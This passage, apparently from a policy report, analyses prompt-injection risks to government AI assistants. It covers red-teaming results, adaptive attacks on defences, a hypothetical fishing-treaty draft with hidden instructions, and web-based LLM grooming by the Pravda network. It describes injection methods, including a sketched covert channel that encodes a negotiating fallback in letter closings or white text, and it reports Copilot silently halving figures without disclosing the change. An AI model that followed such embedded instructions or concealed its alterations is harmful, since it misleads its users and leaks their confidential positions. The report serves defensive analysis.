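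These rates depend heavily on the rules. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is more than most real attackers know. But they had only one turn, so they could not adapt to the agent's reply, and an attack normally succeeded only if it also left no trace in the final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those, so the 16% figure is more relevant to a government that worries about the action itself.

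The competition also tested whether attacks carry over from one model to another. The 44 attacks in the test set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the weak models rarely worked on the strong ones. One template, with small changes of wording, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A foreign service that does not know which model a ministry uses could therefore develop its attacks against the most resistant model it can buy.

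Gray Swan has since held the competition regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a bug bounty on agents in commercial use.

Developers now report results on attacks from these rounds. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, used 1,130 attacks from a later round, chosen because they had worked on several models. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance with 15. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in the comparison, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, though it tested its own models without their additional safeguards.

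Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against attackers who refine their attempts. The table gives the results with the model's extended reasoning switched on.

| Setting | Scenarios and attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Operating a computer by screen and mouse | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
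| Browsing the web | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | None |

The Decoder's headline is based on the last row. No success in 1,290 attempts is impressive, but the ten attempts at each scenario aren't independent, so 129 is the safer sample size. By a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), no success in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. The result was also measured on Anthropic's own product, and a government portal that uses the same model would need equivalent safeguards to match it.

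OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 come from a different test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat worked on Sol. Indirect attacks worked 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. In Anthropic's test the order was reversed, with Sol the most resistant and Luna the least. This suggests that small differences between models depend more on the choice of attacks than on the models themselves.

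Developers also differ in how much they test. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors. A department that compares suppliers by their own published rates could easily reward the one with the easiest test.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

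The 12 defenses covered the main approaches: more careful instructions to the model, training on known attacks, separate filters, and hidden checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Filters generally did no better than the rest, and the most resistant filter still let through 71% of the automated attacks. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of the tests, at least one participant succeeded on every test, while an automated search succeeded on 69% of them.

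The attackers could use a lot of computing power and, in some tests, could see the suspicion score a filter gave each attempt. Real attackers may lack these advantages, but a state can pay for the computing, and it can buy many commercial filters and practise on them. Most of the defences were research proposals tested one at a time, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to a commercial product with several layers of defence. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one component, because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

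### The arithmetic of repetition

A low success rate offers less protection if the attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 50% after 69 attempts, 63% after 100, and 95% after about 300.

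Lowering the attack's success rate from 1% to 0.1% per attempt reduces the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts to just under 10%. But the attacker can regain the original chance of success by making about ten times as many attempts, which takes little effort by email.

Repetition helps less in practice than the formula predicts. The table compares the formula's predictions with measured results. Three of those results come from press coverage of earlier Claude models, in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and a VentureBeat article on Claude Opus 4.6.

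| Model and source | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI | 57% (average of five tasks) | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer, without safeguards, VentureBeat | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
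| GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The main reason is that an average rate mixes easy and hard cases. When Opus 5 operated a computer without safeguards, 15 of 2,800 attack attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13. If every attempt had carried the same independent 0.54% chance of success, 200 attempts would have broken a given scenario about two times in three, but the attacks broke only one of the 14.

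This helps a defender only if the scenario that matters is one that is hard to attack. An attacker who finds a weak scenario will use it again, and Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had succeeded once against a Claude or GPT model succeeded again on the same model at least half the time.

Attempts may also depend on one another, since an attacker who sees why one text failed can write a better one, and later attempts may then be more likely to succeed. Defenders can learn from failed attempts too, so David C advises organisations to log failed tool calls. An attacker will probably need several tries to get the text right, and a department that notices an early one can block the rest. A state can reduce the risk of detection by practising privately on the same commercial model, although it won't have the department's own instructions and tools. CAISI's attacks worked in environments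 they weren't designed for, which suggests that private practice would be worth the effort.

When an attacker sends the same text to many officials, the harm depends partly on whether the attempts succeed or fail together. Suppose an attacker emails the text to 100 officials who use the same assistant, and each copy has a 1% chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one assistant follows the text, and when at least one does, it is usually only one or two. If the outcomes depend entirely on the text, there is a 99% chance that none follows it and a 1% chance that all 100 do. Real cases would fall in between because officials' requests and mailboxes differ. The expected number of successes is one either way, but a department could probably limit the damage from one misled official much more easily than from a hundred who had all read the same false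 summary and could confirm it to one another.

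## Attacks through diplomatic channels

A foreign ministry has to read what other governments send, even if it distrusts them. Checking that the sender is genuine, the usual advice for suspicious email, is less useful here because a genuine letter may come from a government that wants to manipulate the ministry's AI assistant. A seal or an encrypted line helps establish who sent a document, but not whether it is safe to give to a language model.

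In a hypothetical case, two neighbouring countries are negotiating a fishing agreement. The northern foreign ministry sends the southern one a 140-page draft in which it has hidden instructions for an AI assistant. A southern officer asks an assistant to summarise the draft, compare it with internal cables and write a reply. The southern government has publicly demanded 60% of the shared catch, but its minister would settle for 45%, according to one of the cables. An annex to the draft would let the northern coastguard board fishing boats anywhere in the shared waters.

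### Six ways in

The draft would normally arrive with a formal note, a letter between governments in set, impersonal language. A démarche is a formal request or statement of position, which a diplomat often delivers in person, leaving a written copy. The first reader of either is usually a desk officer, who follows one country, and the assistant summarises the text and ranks its urgency. Most notes are short enough for the officer to read in full, so the officer may soon notice a false summary. The risk is greater if an assistant sorts the day's notes before anyone opens them, because it could rank a warning with a deadline last. Delivery on paper doesn't rule this out. After the Connecticut court made the man who had hidden text in his filings submit them on paper, he pointed out that the court would scan the pages and that they could still contain light grey text, according to The Insider's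 *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*.

Negotiators, legal advisers and the ministries responsible for fisheries, ports or customs all read draft treaty texts. They ask the assistant what has changed since the last version, and the obvious risk is that it fails to report a change. An attacker can also use a draft to target the legal advisers' accounts. In December 2025, researchers at PromptArmor hid text in a document, disguised as a witness quotation, and tested it on Vincent, a legal assistant on a platform that governments also use. When they asked Vincent for the document's direct quotations, a fake login page appeared over the chat that would have sent the attacker anything a user typed into it. The supplier has since fixed the flaw, according to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*.

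Visa and consular files come from individuals, so a state can use them without identifying itself. Global Challenges' *Diplomatic Relations, Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Threats* (2025) describes visa processing as automated enough to spare consular officers much of the work of analysing thousands of applications. If an assistant extracts the details and sorts applicants by risk, a hidden instruction in a file could make an intelligence officer look like a routine business traveller. Job applicants already try something similar. A study of 196,682 résumés found hidden instructions in roughly 1% of them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, by Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano, examines the same weakness in assistants that handle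 citizens' documents for local government.

Event invitations go to an ambassador's or minister's private office, where an assistant may check the calendar, propose an answer and book travel. A manipulated assistant could reveal where the minister will be on a given day. In August 2025, researchers used instructions in Google Calendar invitations to open the windows and turn on the boiler in a real apartment, Search Engine Journal reported. An assistant in a private office would have more ordinary tools, but a minister's movements are more valuable to a foreign intelligence service than control of household devices.

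Delegations may share long annexes through a data room, an online folder that both sides can open. Specialists use an assistant to search the folder and may never open most of the files. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) describes an attack that started with a document shared to the victim's Google Drive. The document contained 300 words of hidden text, which diverted ChatGPT from a request to summarise a meeting. In a data room, the other side may also be able to replace a file after security staff have checked it.

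An officer at diplomatic talks may rely on an assistant to translate the other delegation and write the minutes. Because the assistant receives the speech as transcribed text, a spoken sentence could work as an instruction or lead the assistant to record an offer without its condition. This is an inference from how such tools work. The documented abuse of speech was aimed at people instead. TRT World's *Rubio impersonator said to have used AI to contact foreign ministers* reports that in June 2025 somebody used an AI-generated voice to pose as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted three foreign ministers. Transcription could make such impersonation harder to detect, because a minister who reads only the transcript of a voicemail can't hear that the voice is slightly wrong.

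### What the hidden text could do to the draft agreement

The southern officer first asks for a summary. If the model follows the hidden text, the summary leaves out the coastguard's right to board boats. Everything still in the summary is true, so checking its claims against the draft would reveal nothing, and the officer would have to read all 140 pages to notice the omission. Citadelo's *Indirect prompt injection* explains the same technique using a hypothetical contract with a concealed clause.

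A demonstration with Microsoft Word provides firmer evidence. In July 2026, Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy disclosed that hidden text in a source document could make Microsoft 365 Copilot halve every financial figure in the report it was drafting. Copilot also copied the hidden text into the new report in white eight-point type, and mentioned neither change. When Måløy used only that report as the source for another, Copilot halved the figures in that one too, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026). In the fishing case, the northern ministry's text could spread the same way into a southern briefing and then affect the assistants of officials who never received the draft.

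The disclosure reports no attacks on real victims, and the text spreads only when someone asks Copilot to write or edit with the affected file in its context. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* reported that Microsoft blocked the original wording and later moved Copilot to a newer model, but Måløy reworded the text and the attack worked again the next day.

Lawyers would probably find the missing clause before anyone signed the agreement, because they read a final treaty text line by line. By then, the southern government might have based its negotiators' instructions on the summary and traded away other points. Objecting to the boarding clause in the last week, after months of silence, would also look like bad faith.

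The assistant retrieves the southern cables for the comparison while the hidden text is still in its context. The text could lead the model to report 45% as the current southern position and 60% as an old demand. Both figures are in the cables, and the northern ministry doesn't need to know either in advance, since an instruction can refer to negotiating positions in general terms. An officer who had worked on the talks for a year would spot the mistake, but a successor in the first week might not, or a fisheries official who sees only the finished table. Slunkin lists simulated negotiations among the things AI can now do for diplomats, and a simulation that started from 45% could recommend concessions the southern side didn't need to make.

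### The reply as a route for leaks

Drafting the reply is the most dangerous of the three tasks, because the assistant has the cables in its context while it writes a letter that the officer will send to the attacker.

In most attacks that steal information through an assistant, getting the information out takes some ingenuity. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, depended on an image that the chat window fetched automatically. BeyondMachines' *Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability enables data theft through malicious Mermaid diagrams* describes an attack that stole recent emails through a feature for drawing diagrams. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a Microsoft agent that could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and images in those messages could carry data out when the user opened the messages. A supplier can close each of these routes, for example by blocking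 outside images. In diplomatic correspondence, a ministry's own replies could carry the information out, and the ministry can't block those while it is negotiating with the other government.

The officer would presumably notice a draft reply that offered to settle for 45%, but the leak could also be in text the officer doesn't see. In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot copied the instructions into a finished document as white text. The same method could in principle hide a sentence from a cable. The southern officer would approve what looked like an ordinary letter, and the northern ministry would select all the text in the file to read the hidden sentence.

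Even visible, normal words could carry a leak. Suppose the hidden text links four polite closing phrases to four ranges for the lowest share that the southern side would accept. The northern ministry then learns the range from the closing phrase. Three four-way choices of wording in one letter give 64 combinations (six bits), more than enough to identify any whole percentage between 40 and 60. An officer reviewing the letter would find nothing wrong with it, and a filter that searches for classified figures would find none. This attack would be harder than making the model omit a clause, and would probably fail more often, because the model has to find the right figure and apply the code correctly while writing a plausible letter.

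An assistant that drafts the reply without access to the cables can't leak the negotiating position in them, but the reply will be less useful. Some officers may then use a commercial chatbot instead. Digital Watch's *When AI use turns dangerous for diplomats* reports Kurbalija's warning that diplomats' prompts to these chatbots reveal their priorities and internal positions, and that foreign legal systems may give access to the servers that store the prompts. If the northern government could obtain the southern officer's chats that way, it would not need to hide anything in the draft.

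### Stolen mailboxes and intercepted lines

State-linked groups have already used ordinary malware to exploit the trust between foreign ministries. In August 2025, attackers sent emails from a compromised mailbox of the Omani foreign ministry in Paris. According to *CTI Analysis*, a report by the Israeli security company Dream, the attached Word files were disguised as official notices and included a registration form. The files contained instructions to press "Enable Content", which ran a small program inside the document and installed the malware.

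Dream examined 270 emails and found that the attackers had used 104 compromised addresses. Ynet's *Iran launched cyberattack on Gaza ceasefire talks, Israeli firm reports* puts the number of recipients at roughly 200, among them American and Qatari mediators. The two counts are compatible, since Dream's regional figures for embassies, ministries and international organisations add up to 195 recipient addresses, 73 of them in Europe. Dream could not assign another 103 to any region.

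Dream attributes the campaign to Homeland Justice, a group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry. Nelson, in *Iran MOIS phishes 50+ embassies, ministries, international organizations*, reports that the security company ClearSky made the same connection. Both companies are Israeli, so confirmation from a country not in conflict with Iran would make the attribution more secure. The malware's abilities are also uncertain. Ynet says it could read correspondence and record conversations, but Dream's technical analysis describes a program that mainly reported details of the computer and its user, perhaps to prepare for a second stage.

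Neither account mentions an AI assistant, but the campaign shows that a state-linked group could write to around 200 diplomatic addresses while posing as a real foreign ministry. Its malware worked only if the reader opened the file and pressed a button, which security training tells people not to do. Hidden instructions for an assistant would only need the reader to ask for a summary, and disabling macros in Word documents would not stop them.

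Attackers can also interfere with an embassy's internet connection. Microsoft's *Frozen in transit* (2025) describes how Secret Blizzard, a group the US government attributes to Russia's Federal Security Service, has targeted embassies in Moscow through local internet providers since at least 2024. When an embassy computer tested its connection, the group redirected it to a page like those used to log in to hotel Wi-Fi, and then to a download disguised as Kaspersky antivirus software. The download installed root certificates, which a computer uses to decide whether a website is genuine. Microsoft believes this let the group read most of the user's web traffic, including some passwords and login tokens.

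Microsoft thinks the group wanted to collect intelligence and reports no altered documents. However, the group could falsify some traffic. When the malware contacted a web address under the name of DigiCert, a real certificate company, the group could answer in DigiCert's place and send back a script. An attacker in that position could plausibly add a paragraph to a document that an embassy officer downloads. If the embassy's assistant runs in a data centre in its home country and fetches its own web pages, the local internet provider cannot alter those pages, but the officer might still upload the altered document. Microsoft recommends sending all embassy traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a trusted network.

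Stolen mail would also help an attacker write more convincing instructions. Starting in January 2026, hackers linked to China gained access to 68 email accounts at Cuba's embassy in Washington, according to IBTimes UK's *Spying on Its Own Ally*, which cites the security company Gambit Security. Cuba and the United States began high-level talks the following month. Such emails would show an attacker how two governments word their drafts and which file formats they exchange. An attacker can also imitate diplomatic documents without stolen mail. *China-Linked Cyberattack Hits US Diplomats* (Weatherholtz, 2026) describes malware disguised as American diplomatic briefings. Dream attributed the malware to the China-linked group Mustang Panda.

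### No public case of injection by diplomatic document

We found no public case of anyone hiding instructions for an AI assistant in a diplomatic document. This finding is provisional because ministries rarely publish the notes they receive, and a wider search, especially of reporting in other languages, could find one.

The closest match to an attack through diplomatic channels is one of the phishing emails that Barracuda analysed in October 2026. Mascellino reports that it came from a public-sector domain and had the same address in its "From" and "To" fields, so it looked like internal mail. Its hidden text could have led an assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not name a state behind the email, which was apparently meant to steal passwords or install malware.

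The court filings from Brazil and Connecticut resemble the fishing case in that they came from real parties to a dispute, through the official channel, and the court had to read them. But a court has authority over the people who file documents. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* reports that the judge punished the attempt even though no AI had reviewed the filings, and compared the hidden text to a private approach to a judge that the other side can neither see nor answer. The Brazilian court referred the two lawyers to the bar. Two foreign ministries have no such authority above them unless both governments have accepted one.

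### The Vienna Convention and expulsion

If the southern ministry found the hidden text, its most obvious legal remedy would be under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961. Article 41 requires diplomats to respect the host country's laws and not to interfere in its internal affairs. Article 3 lets an embassy gather information about the host country, but only by lawful means. An embassy that knowingly delivered a file designed to extract the minister's fallback position would struggle to defend itself under either article. It is less clear whether the embassy would also have broken the host's computer crime law, since nobody there had logged in to a southern system.

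Diplomats have immunity from prosecution, so the main remedy under the Convention is expulsion. Under Article 9, a host government can declare any diplomat *persona non grata* at any time without giving a reason, and the other government must then recall that person or end their role at the embassy. The southern government would not need evidence that could satisfy a court, but it would need to be confident enough to accept that the northern government would probably expel somebody in return.

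Expulsion is poorly suited to this offence. The diplomat who delivered the draft may not have known about the hidden text. If the ministries exchanged the file by email, no diplomat delivered it, and the Convention deals mainly with embassies and their staff. The southern government could still expel someone as a protest.

The Convention also limits investigations. The southern ministry can freely examine the copy of the draft it received, but Article 24 makes an embassy's archives inviolable, so investigators cannot check whether the embassy's copy contains the same text. Article 27 requires a host country to permit and protect an embassy's official communications, so if Microsoft and the US government are right about Secret Blizzard, the interception in Moscow is a much clearer breach of the Convention than the hidden text in the fishing draft would be.

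### Proof of intent

The southern government can expel a diplomat without proof, but its allies and its own parliament may ask for some, and the wording of the hidden text is a good place to start looking. When instructions for AI reviewers turned up in scientific preprints in 2025, some authors claimed to have planted them as traps for reviewers who relied on AI. According to Search Engine Journal, Zhicheng Lin, who identified 18 such manuscripts, rejected this explanation because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. The Connecticut plaintiff similarly called his text an "audit" of the court, according to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*, although it told any AI model to agree with him. Hidden text that makes an assistant leave the boarding clause out of a summary would be equally hard to explain as a test.

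A ministry could have a better excuse for hidden text that was harmless. It might reasonably want to know whether the other side was feeding confidential drafts to a commercial chatbot, and it could find out with text that only made the chatbot add a recognisable mark to its answer. Researchers at the University of Turin have tested similar probes for peer review.

Even text that plainly favours the northern side doesn't show who inserted it. In *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, Turrin describes hidden instructions in a report on tokenised bank deposits. The publisher was as surprised as he was, and Turrin does not blame it. He points to the practice of giving reports to marketing agencies for formatting. Governments also hire translators, law firms and consultants, and an intelligence service could place the text through one of them. According to Global Challenges, the Vienna Conventions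 cover only relations between states. A private consultant would therefore lack diplomatic immunity, and southern prosecutors could pursue one within their reach.

Sometimes the denial will be true. If northern officials had used an assistant to draft the agreement from a contaminated source document, the assistant could have copied hidden text into the draft without their knowledge, as Copilot did in Måløy's demonstration. The instructions in that text would probably be unrelated to fish.

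### Would a ministry take the risk?

One could reasonably argue that this threat is overstated, because a ministry would lose its credibility if it were caught. Foreign ministries deal with one another for decades, and a recipient that found a single hidden instruction would suspect every earlier document from the same ministry.

The Connecticut case offers some support. Accounts differ on whether the judge found the text on a printout or a court worker noticed odd spacing, but neither version involves special software. The Insider reported that the news site 404 Media also gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff. When asked about the hidden text, it answered that it had noticed and ignored the text, and that the text was a reason to doubt the plaintiff's good faith. This was a single test of a crude text, and a model's account of its own reasoning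 is not reliable evidence of what influenced it. Still, the result suggests that a failed attempt can hurt the sender's case with the assistant as well as with people.

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and brings the sender a gain *G*. The other side eventually discovers it with probability *d*, and discovery causes the sender a loss *L*. On average, the attempt benefits the sender only if *pG* is greater than *dL*. With an illustrative 2% chance of success and 20% chance of discovery, the gain would have to be more than ten times the loss. A few extra percentage points of a fishing quota would hardly justify the risk, and a ministry on good terms with its neighbour would be foolish to try.

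The result depends on the attacker's position, though, because a government that the other side already distrusts has less credibility to lose. A sender can also make discovery less likely by using only visible text, arranged so that an assistant is likely to miss a condition. Lawyers might object to the drafting, but they would struggle to prove that it was meant to mislead an assistant.

The argument fails when the attacker poses as someone else, because the apparent sender is blamed if the attack is discovered. A third country that wanted the fishing talks to collapse could use a stolen northern mailbox to send a revised draft containing clumsy hidden instructions. The talks would suffer if the southern assistant followed the instructions, and might end the same day if a southern officer found them. A ministry that finds hidden text in a diplomatic document should therefore contact the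 apparent sender through a separate channel before expelling any diplomats.

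## Material planted on the public web

A state with no access to a foreign ministry can still publish false claims on the web. If the ministry's assistant searches the web, or runs on a model trained on web text, a page that no official has opened can change its answers. The false claim works without hidden instructions, so a filter for injected commands won't flag the page.

In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, used the term "LLM grooming" for publishing large amounts of material so that language models will learn or cite it. Its researchers Newport and Jankowicz (2025) accused a pro-Russian network of doing this in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Learning and citing are separate routes, and the evidence for them is very different.

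### Retrieval and training

If the assistant cites a planted page, the page reached the model through retrieval. Such a page can affect answers as soon as the search engine has indexed it, and stops doing so when the engine drops it or the supplier blocks the site. Companies already help advertisers get their pages retrieved, a service called generative engine optimisation. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 such companies, and a state could hire one or copy its methods.

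Planted material takes longer to affect an assistant through training. A crawler has to fetch the page, the page has to pass the developer's quality filters, and the claim has to recur often enough to affect the model's weights. Any effect appears months later, in answers that may cite no source, and by then blocking the site no longer helps.

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked for planted material in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train AI models. Its report *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) says that by November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, up from 37 a year earlier. That is still only 0.002% of the number of pages in a single monthly crawl, which contains roughly 2 billion.

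The lab also tested what Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base had retained. Given the opening of a 2023 article in which the Russian state broadcaster RT made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the lab could not get the model to reproduce anything from a different Russian campaign with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Common Crawl had archived many pages of a Chinese network, Glassbridge, without their text, because the text loads through JavaScript, which the crawler doesn't run.

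The lab couldn't run this test on the Pravda network because most of the network's articles are newer than the model's training data. Even if a model can recite an article from its first sentence, it may not repeat the article's claim when asked about it. DFRLab concludes that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future answers, which goes further than this evidence. It also cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model, but that experiment planted a backdoor, which is a different attack. Developers can keep such pages out of training data if they know about them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded the network's domains.

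There is better evidence that states influence models by controlling the press at home. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* links the effect to training on government-influenced text. Beijing censors its press mainly to control what Chinese people read, so most of this is not manipulation of an assistant in the sense used here. But an official who asks in Chinese to get closer to local sources may still get the slanted answer.

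Testers can isolate what a model learned in training by turning web search off. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports on an Estonian benchmark that tested models this way in English, Estonian and Russian. Versions of Claude took six of the top ten places. The ranking doesn't show whether the better models had seen less propaganda or had learned to challenge it.

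### Questions with few reliable sources

A search engine can only rank pages that exist, so a false page about a small village may be the only match for a query, while one about a major battle competes with hundreds of news reports. Researchers call a topic with so little coverage a data void. A state can create one by inventing an event, because no serious newspaper will have covered it.

GDI, which tracks disinformation, gives an example from the war in Ukraine in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Russia's defence ministry claimed that Russia had taken the village of Volnoye. GDI says the claim was false and that only Russian state-aligned sites carried it. The French model Mistral Large was asked eight times whether Russia had taken the village. Its answers ranged from "Yes" with no caveat, which it gave once, to a statement that there was no evidence for the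 claim. An official who asked only once would have received one of these answers without knowing that the model could give others. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to the Russian ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) argues that people are unlikely to encounter planted falsehoods in normal chatbot use, because someone has to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards then have to fail. That is reassuring for the general public, but analysts routinely ask very specific questions about poorly covered topics. They may need to know who commands a particular battalion, who owns a small port operator or what happened overnight in a border district, often before reliable reporters have written anything.

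### The dispute over the Pravda network

The French agency VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. The network published about 3.6 million articles that year. It republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes almost nothing itself, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reported that the German broadcaster NDR found that 80% of the German site's sources were Telegram channels.

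The dispute began in March 2025 with an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that leading chatbots repeated a Moscow-based network's false claims a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues answered in the *Harvard Misinformation Review* that missing sources explained most of the problem. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counted Russian state sources in chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine. Three tests of newer models followed in 2026, by NPR and NewsGuard, by GDI, and by the British think tank Demos. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes the Demos test.

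| Test | Questions and chatbots | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false claims from the Pravda network, 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim | 33% of answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, 4 chatbots, 416 answers | Confirming the claim; citing a Pravda site | 5%; 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions in 5 languages, 4 chatbots, 300 answers | Citing any Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
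| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation, 5 models | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions on Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims, 6 chatbots | Anything short of a clear debunking | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Questions on known data voids, 2 models, 128 answers each | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 70% and 71% |

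The studies' results differ in large part because they asked different questions. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, all 34 answers that cited a Pravda site came from the ten narrower questions, and none came from the three broad ones, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. Maristany de las Casas found Russian state sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions and 24% of answers to demands for material supporting a pro-Russian view. GDI used only topics with almost no mainstream coverage, so its 70% is close to a worst case. Its 128 answers per model include repeats of the same question, so the effective sample is smaller.

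The choice of questions can't explain the whole difference between the first two studies' results. Five of the 13 questions used by Alyukov and colleagues came from the NewsGuard report, and these produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 false answers had been among those 160, the rate would have been 13%, far below NewsGuard's. The two studies also used different sets of chatbots, and Alyukov and colleagues collected their answers almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report. By then, press coverage of the audit may have filled some of the gaps, and companies may have fixed the answers it criticized. Google and Microsoft changed some of their search summaries after NPR's test.

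How answers are scored matters just as much. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard published neither its full questions nor its coding rules, and that it mixed repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as false. The second complaint is harder to sustain because The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* gives separate figures of 48.2% for answers that debunked the claim and 18.2% for inconclusive ones. Without the coding rules, though, outsiders can't check how NewsGuard sorted answers into these categories.

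GDI's headline figure includes Claude's careful answer about Volnoye, even though an analyst would probably find that answer useful. GDI also reports how many of the repeated claims each model presented as true, a stricter measure on which about 20% of Claude's answers and about 34% of Mistral's failed. Using a much looser measure, FDD (2026) found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers from three chatbots, but its top sources included Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency.

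A citation of a Pravda site is also a poor guide to whether the answer is wrong. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash confirmed false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, but never cited a Pravda site. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations, citing Pravda sites in 35% of its answers to the narrower questions, but rarely confirmed a false claim.

Whether the chatbot searched the web matters too. NPR's six chatbots all had web access, but Alyukov and colleagues say in an appendix that they let each chatbot decide whether to search. A chatbot that doesn't search has no new pages to cite, which may explain part of the low citation rate. Searching can also help, because it may turn up a fact-check published after the model's training ended.

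The 2026 tests don't settle the dispute, because none of them repeats the 2025 questions on current models. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that Demos had tested a developer-only OpenAI model that has since been retired. *The Pravda Network and its Impacts on Large Language Models*, by Kurek, Bonilla and colleagues, describes a much larger audit with up to 10,000 prompts, built from the network's own headlines in sceptical and unsceptical versions. The audit's results would be more informative about this network than those of any test in the table.

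### Intent and effect

None of these tests can show what the network's operators want, so the evidence for that comes from elsewhere. The American Sunlight Project found the sites so awkward to use that it doubted humans were the intended readers. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This is good evidence that the idea has supporters in Moscow, but Sadeghi and Blachez don't show that Dougan runs the Pravda network. The network's oldest sites date from 2014, long before chatbots, so influencing models can't have been the original purpose.

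Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas this one translates everything. I find this unconvincing, because a network that republishes everything will have a page on most obscure claims even if nobody selects them. Riddle, a site that covers Russian politics, also considers the NewsGuard and Harvard findings compatible. A false answer can depend both on there being many articles and on few of them being reliable.

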